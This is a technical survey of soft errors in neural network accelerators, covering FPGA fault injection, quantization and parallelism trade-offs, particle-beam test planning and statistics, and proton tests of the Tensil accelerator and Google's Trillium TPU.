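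To inject a fault into block RAM, the researcher can pause the design, change a stored word and resume the design. As with any other memory, the fault model must account for the cell layout, any ECC, and the time until the design overwrites the word. Scrubbing the configuration doesn't correct a wrong weight in block RAM. *Multiple Cell Upset Injection in BRAMs for Xilinx FPGAs* (2018) notes that earlier methods had limited ability to create multi-cell upsets in block RAM, especially those with several wrong bits in one word.

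Souvatzoglou and colleagues also repeated the configuration campaign with smaller samples and concluded that about 16,000 faults, enough for a margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence, give trustworthy results. This holds for the overall shares, but only about 37 of 16,000 faults (0.23%) would cause critical errors, so estimates for individual layers are less reliable. The first layer's critical share was 0.19% in the large campaign and 0.31% in the smaller one. Each fault in this study lasted for only one classification, so some bits counted as harmless could still change the answer for a different image.

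### Fewer bits per number

Quantization shrinks the circuit, which leaves fewer bits for a particle to hit. In *Understanding the Impact of Quantization, Accuracy, and Radiation*, Libano, Wilson and colleagues (2020) compared two digit classifiers on a 16-nanometre FPGA. One used full precision throughout, and the other had one-bit weights in its convolutional layers. They injected about 11 million faults, ran 100 images for each, and estimated the cross section of each design:

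cross section = share of faults that reach the output × essential bits × cross section per bit

The partly binary network was an estimated 39% less sensitive, based on injection and the manufacturer's figure for one bit rather than a beam measurement. However, the share of errors that were critical rose from 26% to 38%. For every 100 errors in the first network, 26 of them critical, the second would have 61, 23 of them critical, so critical errors fell by only about 11%.

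Binary weights also lowered the accuracy without faults from 93% to 88%, which raised the share of wrong answers from 7% to 12%. At sea level, this increase matters far more than radiation does.

A later study avoided this loss and used a real beam. In *How Reduced Data Precision and Degree of Parallelism Impact the Reliability*, Libano, Rech and colleagues (2021) exposed three versions of a digit classifier to neutrons at LANSCE. All three were 95% accurate, and all ran on a 28-nanometre FPGA. Setting the SDC cross section of the FP32 version to 100 gives:

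| Format | All SDCs | Critical share | Critical SDCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 100 | 7% | 7 |
| FP16 | 78 | about 18% | 14 |
| INT8 | 28 | about 15% | 4 |

INT8 is the best choice by either measure. FP16 had fewer errors than FP32 but about twice as many critical errors, which the total cross section doesn't show.

Libano and colleagues attribute the higher critical share in FP16 to its layout. Sign and exponent bits make up 37.5% of an FP16 number and 28% of an FP32 number. That proportion is a third higher in FP16, but the critical share is about two and a half times as high, so the layout can explain only part of the difference. Most of these errors probably came from altered circuits rather than flipped bits in stored numbers, and such faults need not affect every bit position equally.

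The team reran the same image after every wrong output. The second result was also wrong every time, which showed that the fault had persisted. A fault model that lasts for one inference would therefore misrepresent most of the errors on these FPGAs. Transient faults may still occur, because even after 100 errors without one, their true share of errors could be as high as 3%.

### More parallel hardware

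The same beam tests compared two INT8 designs on a newer 16-nanometre FPGA, one with a single processing element per layer and the other with as many as the network could use. The parallel design used 130 times the resources, had a cross section 133 times as large, and was more than 1,000 times faster.

Libano and colleagues compare the designs by the average number of runs between failures:

runs between failures = 1 ÷ (cross section × flux × time per run)

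By this measure the parallel design is over seven times better, and they recommend making accelerators as parallel as possible. The advice suits a computer with a fixed amount of work to finish. But if a camera delivers 30 images a second, both designs run the same number of times per hour, and the parallel one would fail 133 times as often. Idle time between images doesn't protect the accelerator, because a configuration upset that occurs while it waits will still be there when the next image arrives.

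The faster, fully parallel design was clearly safer in one respect, because it never crashed in the beam. It had no control circuit to step through the calculation.

### AMD's Deep Learning Processing Unit

Larger networks usually run on a general accelerator such as AMD's Deep Learning Processing Unit (DPU), a ready-made design that processes one layer after another. AMD doesn't publish its internal structure, so Buccellato and colleagues used a tool called PyXEL to work out which configuration bits it occupies and what kind of resource each bit controls. These are their results for the three main kinds, averaged over 14 image classifiers:

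| Bit controls | No effect | Up to 10% of images change class | More than 10% change class | Hang or crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | 81.9% | 3.9% | 13.2% | 0.7% |
| Lookup tables | 84.7% | 11.4% | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| Flip-flop settings | 88.3% | 4.5% | 6.7% | 0% |

The remaining faults changed only the confidence scores. Wiring faults were four times as likely as lookup-table faults to do severe damage, probably because a wrong table entry matters only for one combination of inputs, while a broken wire affects everything it carries.

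The mix of outcomes was similar for all 14 networks, and Buccellato and colleagues conclude that the effects of hardware faults hardly depend on the model. The comparison is fair because every network received the same 5,000 faults. However, the 70,000 injections therefore covered only 5,000 different faults on the DPU, and any rare but serious fault missing from that sample went untested on every network. The results don't show which function a faulty bit belonged to, but a beam test that Antunes and Podobas summarise traced system failures mainly to the data mover and the instruction scheduler.

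### Finding and repairing one column

Reloading an entire accelerator stops inference, so Vacca and colleagues reload only the broken part. Their systolic array has a test mode that sends known inputs through each column and compares the result with a checksum computed by separate adders. If a column fails, the hardware stops using it and stores the weights the column should have processed. Partial reconfiguration then rewrites that column's circuit while the others continue, and the array processes the stored weights afterwards.

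For an array with 22 units per column, repairing one column took 1.19 milliseconds, 18 times faster than the 21.79 milliseconds for the whole array. For the smallest array, repairing one column was 10 times faster. The reduction given in the paper's abstract is three orders of magnitude, which may refer to lost inference time, since the healthy columns keep working. Columns are repaired one at a time, so reloading everything would be quicker with 19 or more faulty columns.

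The column-by-column version needs 52% more lookup tables and 59% more flip-flops than the plain array, which increases the number of bits that a particle can upset. Vacca and colleagues report repair times and circuit size but no injection campaign, so the share of real configuration faults that the checksums would catch is unknown, as is the effect of a fault in the shared control logic or the checker.

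### An extra connection that slows a signal

Some configuration upsets leave the circuit logically correct but slower. If an upset attaches an unused stretch of wire to one that carries a signal, the driving transistor has to charge both. The added delay is roughly

added delay ≈ 0.69 × resistance × added capacitance

With a resistance of 1,000 ohms and 100 femtofarads of extra capacitance, the signal arrives 69 picoseconds late. This delay causes no error if the path has 200 picoseconds to spare, but with only 50, the receiving flip-flop may capture the old value, as it would with a worn transistor. The hardware may not report the error because nothing is disconnected.

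Darvishi (2026), in *From Routing Delay Shifts to Silent Data Corruption*, looked for this effect by exposing a Zynq UltraScale+ to a neutron beam at TRIUMF in Canada. This AMD chip combines ordinary processor cores with an FPGA. The experiment tested AXI, the bus that connects the processors to accelerators on the FPGA, but did not run a neural network. A second board outside the beam checked the data.

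To detect delays, Darvishi placed ring oscillators near the bus. A ring oscillator is a loop with an inverter in it, so the signal flips each time it goes round. If one trip takes 2 nanoseconds, the loop oscillates at 250 MHz, and an extra 20 picoseconds per trip lowers that to 247.5 MHz. Darvishi counted a lasting frequency shift of more than 0.5% as a delay event.

After 6.0 × 10¹⁰ neutrons per square centimetre, and alongside 2.48 million correct transfers, the results were:

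| Event | Count | Cross section | Shortly after a delay event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay event | 8 | 1.33 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm² | |
| Bus stalled or timed out | 21 | 3.50 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm² | 3 |
| Bus reported an error | 14 | 2.33 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm² | 2 |
| Silent data corruption | 18 | 3.00 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm² | 4 |

At sea level, the 53 bus failures correspond to about 11 FIT. The delay cross section covers only the oscillators' wiring, so it is a poor guide to the whole chip. It is also imprecise because it is based on eight events, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm².

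### Do the delays cause the bus errors?

Nine of the 53 bus failures came within a set time after a delay event. Darvishi treats this as a statistical association and says that it doesn't prove causation. Even the association is uncertain, because the paper doesn't give the length of the time window. If the failures were independent and had nothing to do with the delays, the number falling inside the windows would depend only on how much of the exposure the windows cover:

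| Share of exposure inside the windows | Failures expected there by chance | Probability of nine or more |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.7 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 5.3 | 8% |
| 17% | 9.0 | more than half |

The evidence is strong in the first case but worthless in the last. One lasting upset can disturb many transfers, so failures may also come in groups, which would make a coincidence more likely than the table suggests.

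A more serious, physical objection is that the oscillators are separate from the bus, so a slow oscillator cannot make the bus fail. One particle could cause both the slowdown and the bus failure only if it flipped several bits or if a single upset affected both circuits, for example by joining an oscillator's wire to a bus wire. The measured delays show that neutrons can slow wires in this region, but not that a slow wire corrupted the data.

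Darvishi also injected upsets into the regions around the eight oscillators. Six regions showed a delay, and four of those also had bus errors. This confirms that both effects can start in the same region, but each region contains many bits, and different bits may cause the delays and the bus errors. The agreement with the beam results is slightly less complete than it appears, because the paper lists one oscillator as stable in one place and delayed in another.

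Two further experiments could settle the question. The first is to inject exactly the bits that flipped before a failure. Baker (2025), in *Post-Irradiation Fault Injection for Complex FPGA Designs*, did this for other FPGA circuits and identified the upsets that caused particular failures, some of which required several bits to flip at once. Because of a logging mistake, one test reproduced only 11% of the failures, and Baker estimates that correct logs would have raised this to about 80%. The second experiment is to repeat the injection with a slower clock, which should eliminate errors caused by late signals but not those caused by broken or joined wires.

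### Faults that configuration injection misses

Flipping configuration bits one at a time leaves out several kinds of fault, even if the campaign tests every bit:

- **Hidden state.** Some registers, including those that manage configuration and reset, are outside the memory that the injector can write. An upset there can stop the whole device.
- **Transients.** A brief pulse in logic or on the clock wiring changes no configuration bit. RTL or gate-level simulation can cover some of these.
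- **Hard processor blocks.** The processor cores and memory controllers on a Zynq chip are fixed circuits. They often supply the images and check the answers, so a fault there can look like a fault in the accelerator.
- **Multi-cell upsets.** One particle can flip several configuration bits, and the injector has to be told which ones flip together.

Multi-cell upsets matter most for designs that use triplication, in which three copies of a circuit vote on the result. A single-cell upset usually breaks one copy, and the other two outvote it. An upset of several cells can break two copies, or a copy and the voter. Pérez-Celis, Thurlow and Wirthlin (2021) state in *Emulating Radiation-Induced Multicell Upset Patterns in SRAM FPGAs With Fault Injection* that multi-cell upsets cause more than half of the failures in triplicated FPGA designs. A single-bit campaign could therefore find almost no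 failures in such a design and greatly overestimate its reliability.

Their remedy is to extract the patterns from earlier beam tests and inject those. A related thesis, *Statistical Method for Extracting Radiation-Induced Multi-Cell Upsets* (Perez Celis, 2021), reports that this reproduced failures seen in the beam and caused more failures than the beam did. An injector can try damaging patterns far more often than neutrons produce them, so causing more failures doesn't necessarily make injection a better match for the beam, and each pattern needs a weight based on its measured frequency. *Identifying Radiation-Induced Micro-SEFIs in SRAM FPGAs* (Pérez-Celis, 2021) describes even larger events, each of which upsets many configuration bits at once, and shows that injection can reproduce these too.

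## Planning, running and counting a particle-beam test

Fault injection cannot measure how often faults occur, so researchers also run the accelerator in a particle beam. Beam time is scarce, so a team must choose the particle, facility, exposed area, workload, monitors and flux before it arrives.

### Choosing the particle and the facility

Testing a neural network accelerator meant for cars, data centres or aircraft requires neutrons with energies like those in the atmosphere. ISIS gives ChipIr's flux as 5.8 million neutrons above 10 MeV per square centimetre per second, with energies up to 800 MeV. Besides LANSCE and TRIUMF, Cazzaniga (2025) lists similar facilities in China, in Osaka and at CERN, whose beam mixes several kinds of particle.

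An AI accelerator for a satellite needs testing with both protons and heavy ions. Protons pass easily through a chip's package, but most heavy-ion beams stop within tens or hundreds of micrometres of silicon, so testers have to open the package and sometimes grind down the chip. This is difficult with a large processor that needs cooling. A few facilities have heavy-ion beams with enough energy to pass through the package. In September 2026, the University of Maribor used such a beam at CERN to test AI accelerators without opening their packages.

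Testing a whole board with protons is cheaper, but it gives little information about the effects of heavy ions. NASA (2017) estimates that an untested commercial board could suffer up to 0.1 single-event effects a day, and that testing with protons at about 200 MeV can lower this worst-case estimate only to 0.01 a day.

Several bodies publish standards for these tests:

- For use on the ground, JEDEC's *Test Method for Beam Accelerated Soft Error Rate* (2021), known as JESD89-3B, covers neutron and proton beams.
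- For aircraft, the guidance is IEC's *Process management for avionics* (2017), part 2 of IEC 62396.
- For protons between 40 and 500 MeV, there is JEDEC's *Test Standard for the Measurement of Proton Radiation Single Event Effects* (2013), or JESD234.
- For heavy ions, there are JEDEC's *Test Procedure for the Management of Single-Event Effects in Semiconductor Devices* (2017), or JESD57A, and ASTM's *Standard Guide for the Measurement of Single Event Phenomena (SEP)* (2024), or F1192-24.
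- For European space projects, ESA's *Single Event Effects Test Method and Guidelines* (2014), or ESCC 25100, covers both protons and heavy ions.

None of these documents is sufficient on its own. In *Test Standards*, a lecture on the JEDEC documents for protons and heavy ions, George (2019) tells engineers to combine them with other guides and use their own judgement. JESD89-3B is written for memory arrays and flip-flops, and ESA's method defines upsets, transients and functional interrupts but not misclassifications. A team testing a neural network therefore has to define failure itself, preferably before it has seen any failures.

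### Deciding what the beam should hit

A narrow beam makes it easier to attribute errors to the chip, while a wide one tests the system as customers will use it. ChipIr's collimator, an adjustable opening, can set the beam from 3 to 25 centimetres across. ESA requires the beam to be uniform to within 10% over the device, so the team needs to know exactly where the silicon is.

The beam can also cause failures in hardware around the chip being tested. *Soft Error Rate Test Methodology for Advance Process Nodes Under Neutron Beam* (Gupta, Lo and Callegari, 2024) reports that when NVIDIA put a full PC with a GPU in ChipIr's beam, too high a flux made the peripheral components fail. NVIDIA now uses dedicated test chips. Only the chips are in the beam, four at a time, and the electronics that drive them sit in a shielded cadmium box that absorbs slow neutrons. This setup gives precise upset rates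 for memory cells and flip-flops, but it cannot show how those upsets affect a neural network.

If control circuits have to be on the irradiated chip, the team can protect them. In their test of a spiking network, Nijsink and colleagues triplicated the communication and configuration circuits so that a strike there would be less likely to cut off the experiment. However, the results then exclude failures that would occur in unprotected control circuits.

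### Preparing the workload, the reference outputs and the watchdogs

The workload should be the real network with its real software, number format and batch size, running on a fixed set of inputs. As in fault injection, the team first saves fault-free outputs as a reference. It should repeat these runs long enough to learn how often the system fails or changes its answers without radiation, since an unstable driver can cause errors that look much like radiation effects.

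The reference should contain all the network's output scores as well as the winning class. During the test, a computer outside the beam room should receive each output as soon as it is ready, with a timestamp that the team can match to the facility's flux record.

Crashes are usually the most common failure, so recovery has to be automatic. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues used two watchdogs for their GPU tests. A software watchdog killed and restarted the program if it stopped responding for a set time. If the host computer stopped responding to network requests, a hardware watchdog cut its power and switched it back on. They tested each network for at least 24 hours, not counting setup, result checking and crash recovery.

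Particles keep arriving while the system reboots, when no monitor can register a wrong output. ESA calls this period dead time and requires a flux low enough to keep it below 20% of the active time. The team also has to exclude particles that arrive during dead time from the fluence, or the calculated cross section will be too low.

### Setting the flux

If the flux is too high, two particles can disturb the same inference. This almost never happens in normal use, so the resulting failures would be misleading. For example, two separate upsets might cause more errors than an error-correcting code can correct, or a crash might hide a wrong answer that came just before it.

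Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues kept the error rate below one per 1,000 runs for this reason. If errors are independent and a run has m of them on average, the share of faulty runs with more than one error is

1 − m · e^(−m) ÷ (1 − e^(−m))

For small m, this is about m ÷ 2:

| Average errors per run | Faulty runs with more than one error |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05% |
| 0.1 | 5% |
| 1 | 42% |

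The rule limits only visible errors, and most upsets don't change the output. If one upset in 100 does, a system with one error per 1,000 runs has an upset in about one run in ten. These upsets can build up in weights or in an FPGA's configuration, so the team should also reload anything that persists between runs, both at fixed intervals and after every error.

Some tests let bit flips accumulate on purpose. Nijsink and colleagues did this to see how a spiking network ages under radiation. Their network used only about 4% of its weight memory, and one of the used bits flipped about every 20 minutes, so a four-hour run collected about 12 relevant flips. A device at sea level would take more than half a million years to receive the same fluence, so the results apply to long exposure to strong radiation, not to devices on the ground.

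### How long the test has to run

Suppose earlier work suggests a cross section of 10⁻⁹ cm² and the flux is 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second. The expected rate is

10⁻⁹ × 3.5 × 10⁶ = 0.0035 events per second

or one event every 286 seconds. Collecting 100 events takes about 8 hours and a fluence of 10¹¹ neutrons per square centimetre. Each hour in this beam delivers as many neutrons as about 110,000 years at sea level.

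With these numbers, each run has to be shorter than 0.286 seconds to stay below one error per 1,000 runs. If a run takes two seconds, the team has to cut the flux to a seventh of its value, and the 100 events then take 56 hours. A one-minute reboot after every event would bring dead time to 21% of active time, just over ESA's limit.

How many events are enough depends on the precision the team needs. Since particles arrive at random, the count follows a Poisson distribution. For N observed events, the exact 95% limits on the expected number are

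lower limit = ½ · χ²(0.025; 2N)

upper limit = ½ · χ²(0.975; 2N + 2)

Here χ²(p; k) is the value below which a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom falls with probability p, which any spreadsheet can calculate. When N is zero, the lower limit is zero. ESA tabulates the results:

| Events observed | 95% interval | Relative to the count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.69 | |
| 1 | 0.025 to 5.57 | −98% to +457% |
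| 7 | 2.81 to 14.4 | −60% to +106% |
| 10 | 4.80 to 18.4 | −52% to +84% |
| 100 | 81.4 to 122 | −19% to +22% |
| 400 | 362 to 441 | −10% to +10% |

So 100 events give a margin of roughly 20%. In the example, the failure rate at sea level would be 13 FIT, with an interval from 10.6 to 15.9. Counting many more than 400 events is rarely worthwhile, because the fluence is usually known only to within about 10%.

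The confidence interval has to be calculated separately for each kind of event. If only one event in ten is a critical SDC, the eight-hour test yields ten of them, and the true critical rate could be anywhere from half to almost twice the measured rate. Getting 100 critical SDCs would take 80 hours, so a test planned around the total event rate can easily record too few of them.

A test with no events still gives an upper limit. The chance of seeing nothing when the expected number is μ is e^(−μ), which falls to 5% when μ is 2.996. With 95% confidence, therefore,

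cross section < 2.996 ÷ fluence

After the same eight hours without an event, the cross section would be below 3 × 10⁻¹¹ cm², or about 0.4 FIT at sea level. ESA and the JEDEC standards use about 3.7 instead of 2.996, because they take the upper end of a two-sided interval. Either value is acceptable if the report states which one it uses.

A beam test can count many errors and still miss weak spots. In George's example, a million heavy ions per square centimetre produce 100 errors in a device with a cross section of 10⁻⁴ cm². Each square centimetre contains 100 million square micrometres, so the ions hit at most 1% of them. A small control register that hangs the whole chip could easily be in the other 99%. With protons, a typical fluence of 10¹⁰ per square centimetre puts about 100 particles through every square micrometre, though only a few of them react.

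### A proton test of the Tensil accelerator

*Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test in unusual detail, including what went wrong. The team put a version of Tensil, an accelerator whose RTL code is public, with a 16×16 systolic array on the FPGA part of a Zynq chip. The chip's processor cores ran Linux, and a separate memory chip next to it held the weights and data and had no ECC.

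The team ran ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on ten CIFAR-10 images that it had classified correctly before the test. They ran it in blocks of 100 inferences, each on one of these images chosen at random. Before each block, the software reloaded the FPGA's circuit and tested 10 MB of memory. After each block, it reloaded the circuit and the network's weights.

The team used protons of 20, 40 and 58 MeV and delivered 6.19 × 10¹⁰ protons per square centimetre in the monitored runs. The workload stopped seven times. Restarting the program ended two of these interruptions, and a reboot or board reset ended four. The remaining one ended after the team had stopped the beam and cycled the power, so it is unclear whether the power cycle was necessary. On two other occasions, the accelerator kept running but gave wrong classes.

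The longer of these output corruptions began in the middle of a block. The first 61 answers were correct, and the next 39 were all "bird", although none of the ten images shows a bird. The monitors recorded the following:

| Monitor | Reading for that block |
|---|---|
| Program | running, no error |
| Time between answers | 23 to 24 milliseconds, as usual |
| Linux kernel log | no related message |
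| Memory test | passed |
| Supply voltages and currents | normal |
| Comparison with the correct class | 39 wrong answers in a row |

Several of these monitors were unlikely to detect the problem. The memory test ran before the inferences and covered 0.5% of the memory. The software sampled the power supply only before and after the inferences. The accelerator's driver sends no messages to the kernel log. A watchdog that checks whether a system is running and on time would have let all 39 wrong answers through. Only the comparison with known answers, which Memon and colleagues added for the experiment, revealed them.

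The constant answer "bird" rules out two simple explanations. If the output buffer had frozen, the accelerator would have repeated its last correct answer, "dog". If all the scores had become zero, the software would have picked the first class on the list, "airplane". A damaged constant in the last layer, a stuck accumulator or an instruction sequence that skipped layers could each produce a constant "bird". Memon and colleagues saved only the winning class, so they cannot tell which of these happened.

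### Counting onsets

The 39 wrong answers came from one lasting fault, so they count as one event. Counting each answer separately would make that episode's contribution to the cross section 39 times too large, and the Poisson interval would be much too narrow because it assumes independent events.

Memon and colleagues therefore count onsets, meaning the first abnormal observation after normal operation or after a recovery action. Later abnormal observations belong to the same event until normal operation returns or the team takes another recovery action. The length of an episode is a separate result. This episode lasted at least 39 answers, or about 0.9 seconds, but its full length is unknown because the scheduled reload ended the observation.

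The same problem can arise with error reports. One address in the processor's on-chip memory produced corrected-error messages in nine blocks. On this chip, ECC corrects the data it delivers but leaves the wrong bit in the memory, so one upset triggers a message every time a program reads the word. The team therefore counted the messages from all nine blocks as one episode.

Some cases are ambiguous even with a clear counting rule. The block after the "bird" block failed to start, as did the block after the other output corruption. In each case, one fault may have caused both the wrong answers and the interruption that followed, which would reduce the count from nine events to eight or seven. In another run, the board failed again after a reboot without completing a block in between. Memon and colleagues counted two interruptions because a reboot is a recovery action, but a reader could reasonably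 count one. With so few events, each choice visibly changes the results, so they also report the alternatives.

### Matching the fluence to each monitor

A particle belongs in the denominator only if the relevant monitor could have registered its effect. Of the 6.19 × 10¹⁰ protons per square centimetre, 4.29 × 10¹⁰ arrived while the workload was in operation. The rest came before the first block, after the last one or during recovery. For the seven interruptions, all of which occurred in the wide beam, dividing by the operational fluence gives

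7 ÷ (1.93 × 10¹⁰) = 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm²

with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Using the whole fluence of those runs would have given only 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Wrong answers need a smaller denominator because many of the answers are missing. The team started 92 blocks, of which nine never finished. For another 21, the record of the predicted classes was lost. That leaves 62 blocks in which a wrong answer could have come to light. Memon and colleagues scale the fluence of each run accordingly:

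verified fluence = operational fluence × blocks with records ÷ blocks started

Only nine of the 21 blocks in the 58 MeV run had records, which reduces the operational fluence from 0.86 × 10¹⁰ to 0.37 × 10¹⁰. With this reduced fluence, the two output corruptions across the wide-beam runs give a cross section of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm², with an interval from 0.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm².

This correction assumes that the missing blocks were like the others, which there is some reason to doubt. Records survived for 42 of the 43 blocks at 20 MeV, but for only 20 of the 49 at higher energies, where both output corruptions occurred. In the 58 MeV run, all eight finished blocks without records also had corrected memory errors. If whatever lost the records also tended to corrupt outputs, the true cross section is higher than the corrected estimate.

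Much of the remaining fluence arrived while the accelerator was idle. The 100 inferences took 2.34 seconds, but blocks began about 40 seconds apart. A brief fault in the arithmetic could change an answer only during those 2.34 seconds, whereas an upset in the FPGA's configuration could occur during the memory test and corrupt later answers. If the team had counted only the fluence during inference, the cross section would be about 17 times larger. The cross section for an accelerator that runs continuously probably lies between these two values, and a test that kept the accelerator busy would have measured it.

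### Why the memory chip cannot be blamed

The team used a narrow beam aimed at the Zynq chip and a wide one that also covered the memory chip and other parts of the board. All nine events occurred in the wide beam, which might suggest that the unprotected memory was to blame. The order of the runs makes that conclusion unsafe:

| Run | Beam | Energy | Fluence in operation (10¹⁰ per cm²) | Earlier dose | Interruptions | Output corruptions |
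|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | narrow | 20 MeV | 1.19 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | narrow | 40 MeV | 1.17 | 55 Gy | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | wide | 20 MeV | 0.78 | 86 Gy | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | wide | 40 MeV | 0.29 | 129 Gy | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | wide | 58 MeV | 0.86 | 164 Gy | 4 | 1 |

The gray (Gy) measures the energy that radiation deposits per kilogram of material, here water. The dose column totals the earlier monitored runs but omits five unmonitored exposures from the same day. Both narrow runs came first, when the board had accumulated the least dose. If accumulated dose had made the board less stable, the table would look much the same even with a healthy memory chip.

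Memon and colleagues also test whether the difference could be chance. They compare only runs at the same energy, which leaves three interruptions. If the width of the beam made no difference, each would fall in the wide beam with a probability equal to that beam's share of the fluence. At 20 MeV the share is 0.78 ÷ 1.97, or 0.396, and at 40 MeV it is 0.29 ÷ 1.46, or 0.199. The probability that all three do so is

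0.396 × 0.199² ≈ 0.016

That probability depends on uncertain timing, because two of the three interruptions come from about four minutes of run 4, whose timing is uncertain by up to two and a half minutes. Under other reasonable readings of the records, it could be as high as 0.46. Even a low probability would not separate the effect of the beam's width from that of the order of the runs.

Even if beam width were the cause, the memory might not be responsible, since the wide beam also hit other circuits on the board. The narrow beam may also have hit part of the memory. Its opening was 25 millimetres across and the Zynq package is 19, so it could have hit the edge of the memory chip next to it. Memon and colleagues draw the same conclusion and recommend that future tests randomise the order of the beam sizes. Alternating narrow and wide runs on several boards would have shown whether failures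 depended on beam width or dose.

### Other ways to get a wrong answer

Material in front of the chip slows the beam's particles and can stop them. According to George, a 40 MeV proton stops after 8.2 millimetres of silicon, so a centimetre of solid aluminium heatsink would block it, and a thinner one would slow it to an energy the team did not intend to test. Memon and colleagues removed the heatsink. If a processor needs its cooler, ESA's rule for material in the path requires the team to measure the beam energies behind it, or to measure them in front and calculate the energies behind.

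Neutrons pass through a heatsink more easily, but their mix of energies can still shift. ChipIr has a steel and polyethylene filter that reduces the flux of fast neutrons tenfold. When Gupta and colleagues used it, they measured much higher FIT rates than they expected. According to their slides, they expected FIT to fall tenfold as well, which is odd because a FIT rate shouldn't depend on the beam's flux. At least part of the excess is plausibly due to the filter slowing many neutrons to below 10 MeV. These neutrons can still upset very small memory cells, but a fluence that counts only neutrons above 10 MeV omits them.

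The energy threshold can cause an error even without a filter. At ChipIr, Gupta and colleagues multiply the fluence above 10 MeV by 1.84 to get the full-spectrum fluence. The usual sea-level flux includes only neutrons above 10 MeV, so multiplying it by a cross section based on the full-spectrum fluence gives a failure rate 46% too low.

Crashes can hide silent errors. Suppose a program runs for 60 seconds and compares its outputs only at the end, while crashes occur every 300 seconds on average. About 9% of the silent errors would be lost because the program crashes before the comparison. Sending out each result as soon as it is computed avoids most of this loss. Rebooting in the beam can also fail, as it did repeatedly in run 4 of the Tensil test. At that flux, interruptions came every few minutes and a boot took about one minute, so Memon and colleagues think the beam alone could explain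 the failures. Stopping the beam during recovery, where the facility allows it, saves time and makes the record less confusing.

Accumulated dose is mainly a problem with charged particles. By George's figures, 6.3 × 10¹⁰ protons per square centimetre at 50 MeV deposit 10 kilorads, or 100 Gy, in silicon. At that energy, a test that needs 10¹¹ protons per square centimetre to collect 100 events gives the chip about 16 kilorads, which can increase leakage currents and change how easily cells flip. ESA recommends watching the supply current and repeating a reference measurement during the test. If the reference result drifts, the later runs were made on a damaged chip. ESA also asks for at least two samples and recommends three, while the JEDEC proton standard recommends five, so that no single chip absorbs the whole dose.

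A checker that saves only the top class will miss most of the errors. Memon and colleagues cite a neutron test by Agiakatsikas and colleagues, in which an accelerator on a similar chip ran the image classifier ResNet-50 5,985 times. The checker compared the numerical outputs and found 2,886 runs with altered numbers but the right class, and 46 with the wrong class. A top-class checker would have reported only the 46. That may be enough to estimate the misclassification rate, but a simulated fault model must also reproduce the errors that leave the class unchanged, and 46 events provide little data for checking it.

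About half of those 5,985 runs had an error of some kind, far above one in 1,000. At that rate, either many runs had more than one error or some errors lasted from one run to the next. The totals therefore count affected runs, and calculating a cross section for independent events would require the results in the order they occurred.

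## What beam tests of neural network accelerators have measured

Published beam tests of neural network accelerators give cross sections for different events, from one flipped memory bit to a misclassified image. Some also omit the number of events, which a reader needs to calculate a confidence interval.

### Google's Trillium TPU under protons

Trillium is a Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) that Google uses in its data centres. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) exposed Trillium chips running at full power to a beam of 67 MeV protons to find out whether such chips could work in satellites. The beam covered both the processor and its stacked memory (HBM). It came from below, through the chassis, a small heatsink and the circuit board, so the protons reached the chip with a range of energies below 67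 MeV.

The team ran memory tests that logged each error and continued, calculations that used the arithmetic units but little HBM, and a complete transformer model. The calculations and the transformer stopped at the first significant error, and the team recorded the dose up to that point. They measured dose in rads (100 rad make one gray) and took one rad to mean about 7.9 million protons per square centimetre, so

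cross section = 1 ÷ (7.9 × 10⁶ × dose per event in rad)

| Event | Dose per event | Cross section per chip | Events a year at 150 rad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent data corruption (SDC) | 14.4 to 20 rad | 6.3 to 8.8 × 10⁻⁹ cm² | 7.5 to 10 |
| Memory error that ECC could not correct | 44 rad | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ cm² | 3.4 |
| System crash | 5,000 rad | 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ cm² | 0.03 |

The paper gives a count only for memory errors. There were 203, so the memory-error figure is accurate to about 14%, apart from errors in the dose. The crash figure is probably based on very few events, since even a chip that received the highest dose in the test, 15,000 rad, would have crashed only about three times.

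The cross sections also depend on the protons' energy at the chip. If the protons had slowed to 50 MeV, then by George's figures one rad would correspond to 6.3 million protons, and all three cross sections would be 25% higher.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues conclude that the silent errors came from logic and on-chip memory, because wrong data appeared without any error report from the HBM. That is probably true of most of the errors. But ECC can miss or wrongly "correct" an error of three or more bits, which would also produce wrong data without an error report. The HBM's firmware reports corrected errors only above a threshold set by the vendor, so the test couldn't show how many errors ECC had corrected.

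### From dose to errors per year

The last column of the table uses Google's estimate of the dose in a low orbit that stays in nearly constant sunlight, behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimetres of aluminium. For SDCs, this gives 150 ÷ 20 = 7.5 and 150 ÷ 14.4 = 10.4 per chip per year.

This assumes that a rad in orbit causes as many errors as a rad in the beam, which need not be true. Dose measures only the total energy that particles deposit. Heavy ions contribute very little to the yearly dose, but each is far more likely than a proton to upset a cell. A slow proton deposits more energy than a fast one, so it takes fewer slow protons to deliver the same dose. The true rate could be higher or lower. To predict it properly, one must multiply the cross section for each kind and energy of particle by its flux in orbit and add up the results. That requires tests with heavy ions and at several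 proton energies, whereas Google used one proton beam.

At one inference per second, Google's average of one SDC per 17 rad means one error in about 3.6 million inferences. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think this rate is probably acceptable for inference but don't settle whether it is acceptable for training. Training is a concern because 1,000 chips training one model in orbit would together have an SDC about every hour.

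The host computer may be a bigger problem than the TPU for keeping a satellite running. Its processor crashed once per 450 rad, and its memory caused a crash once per 400 rad. Together, these faults would crash the host about every 17 months in orbit, compared with once every 33 years for a TPU chip.

The same test suggests that Trillium's SDC rate at sea level is roughly 80 to 115 FIT, if protons and neutrons are equivalent at these energies. A data centre with 10,000 chips would then have a silent error from neutrons every five to seven weeks.

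### Total dose and the first flight

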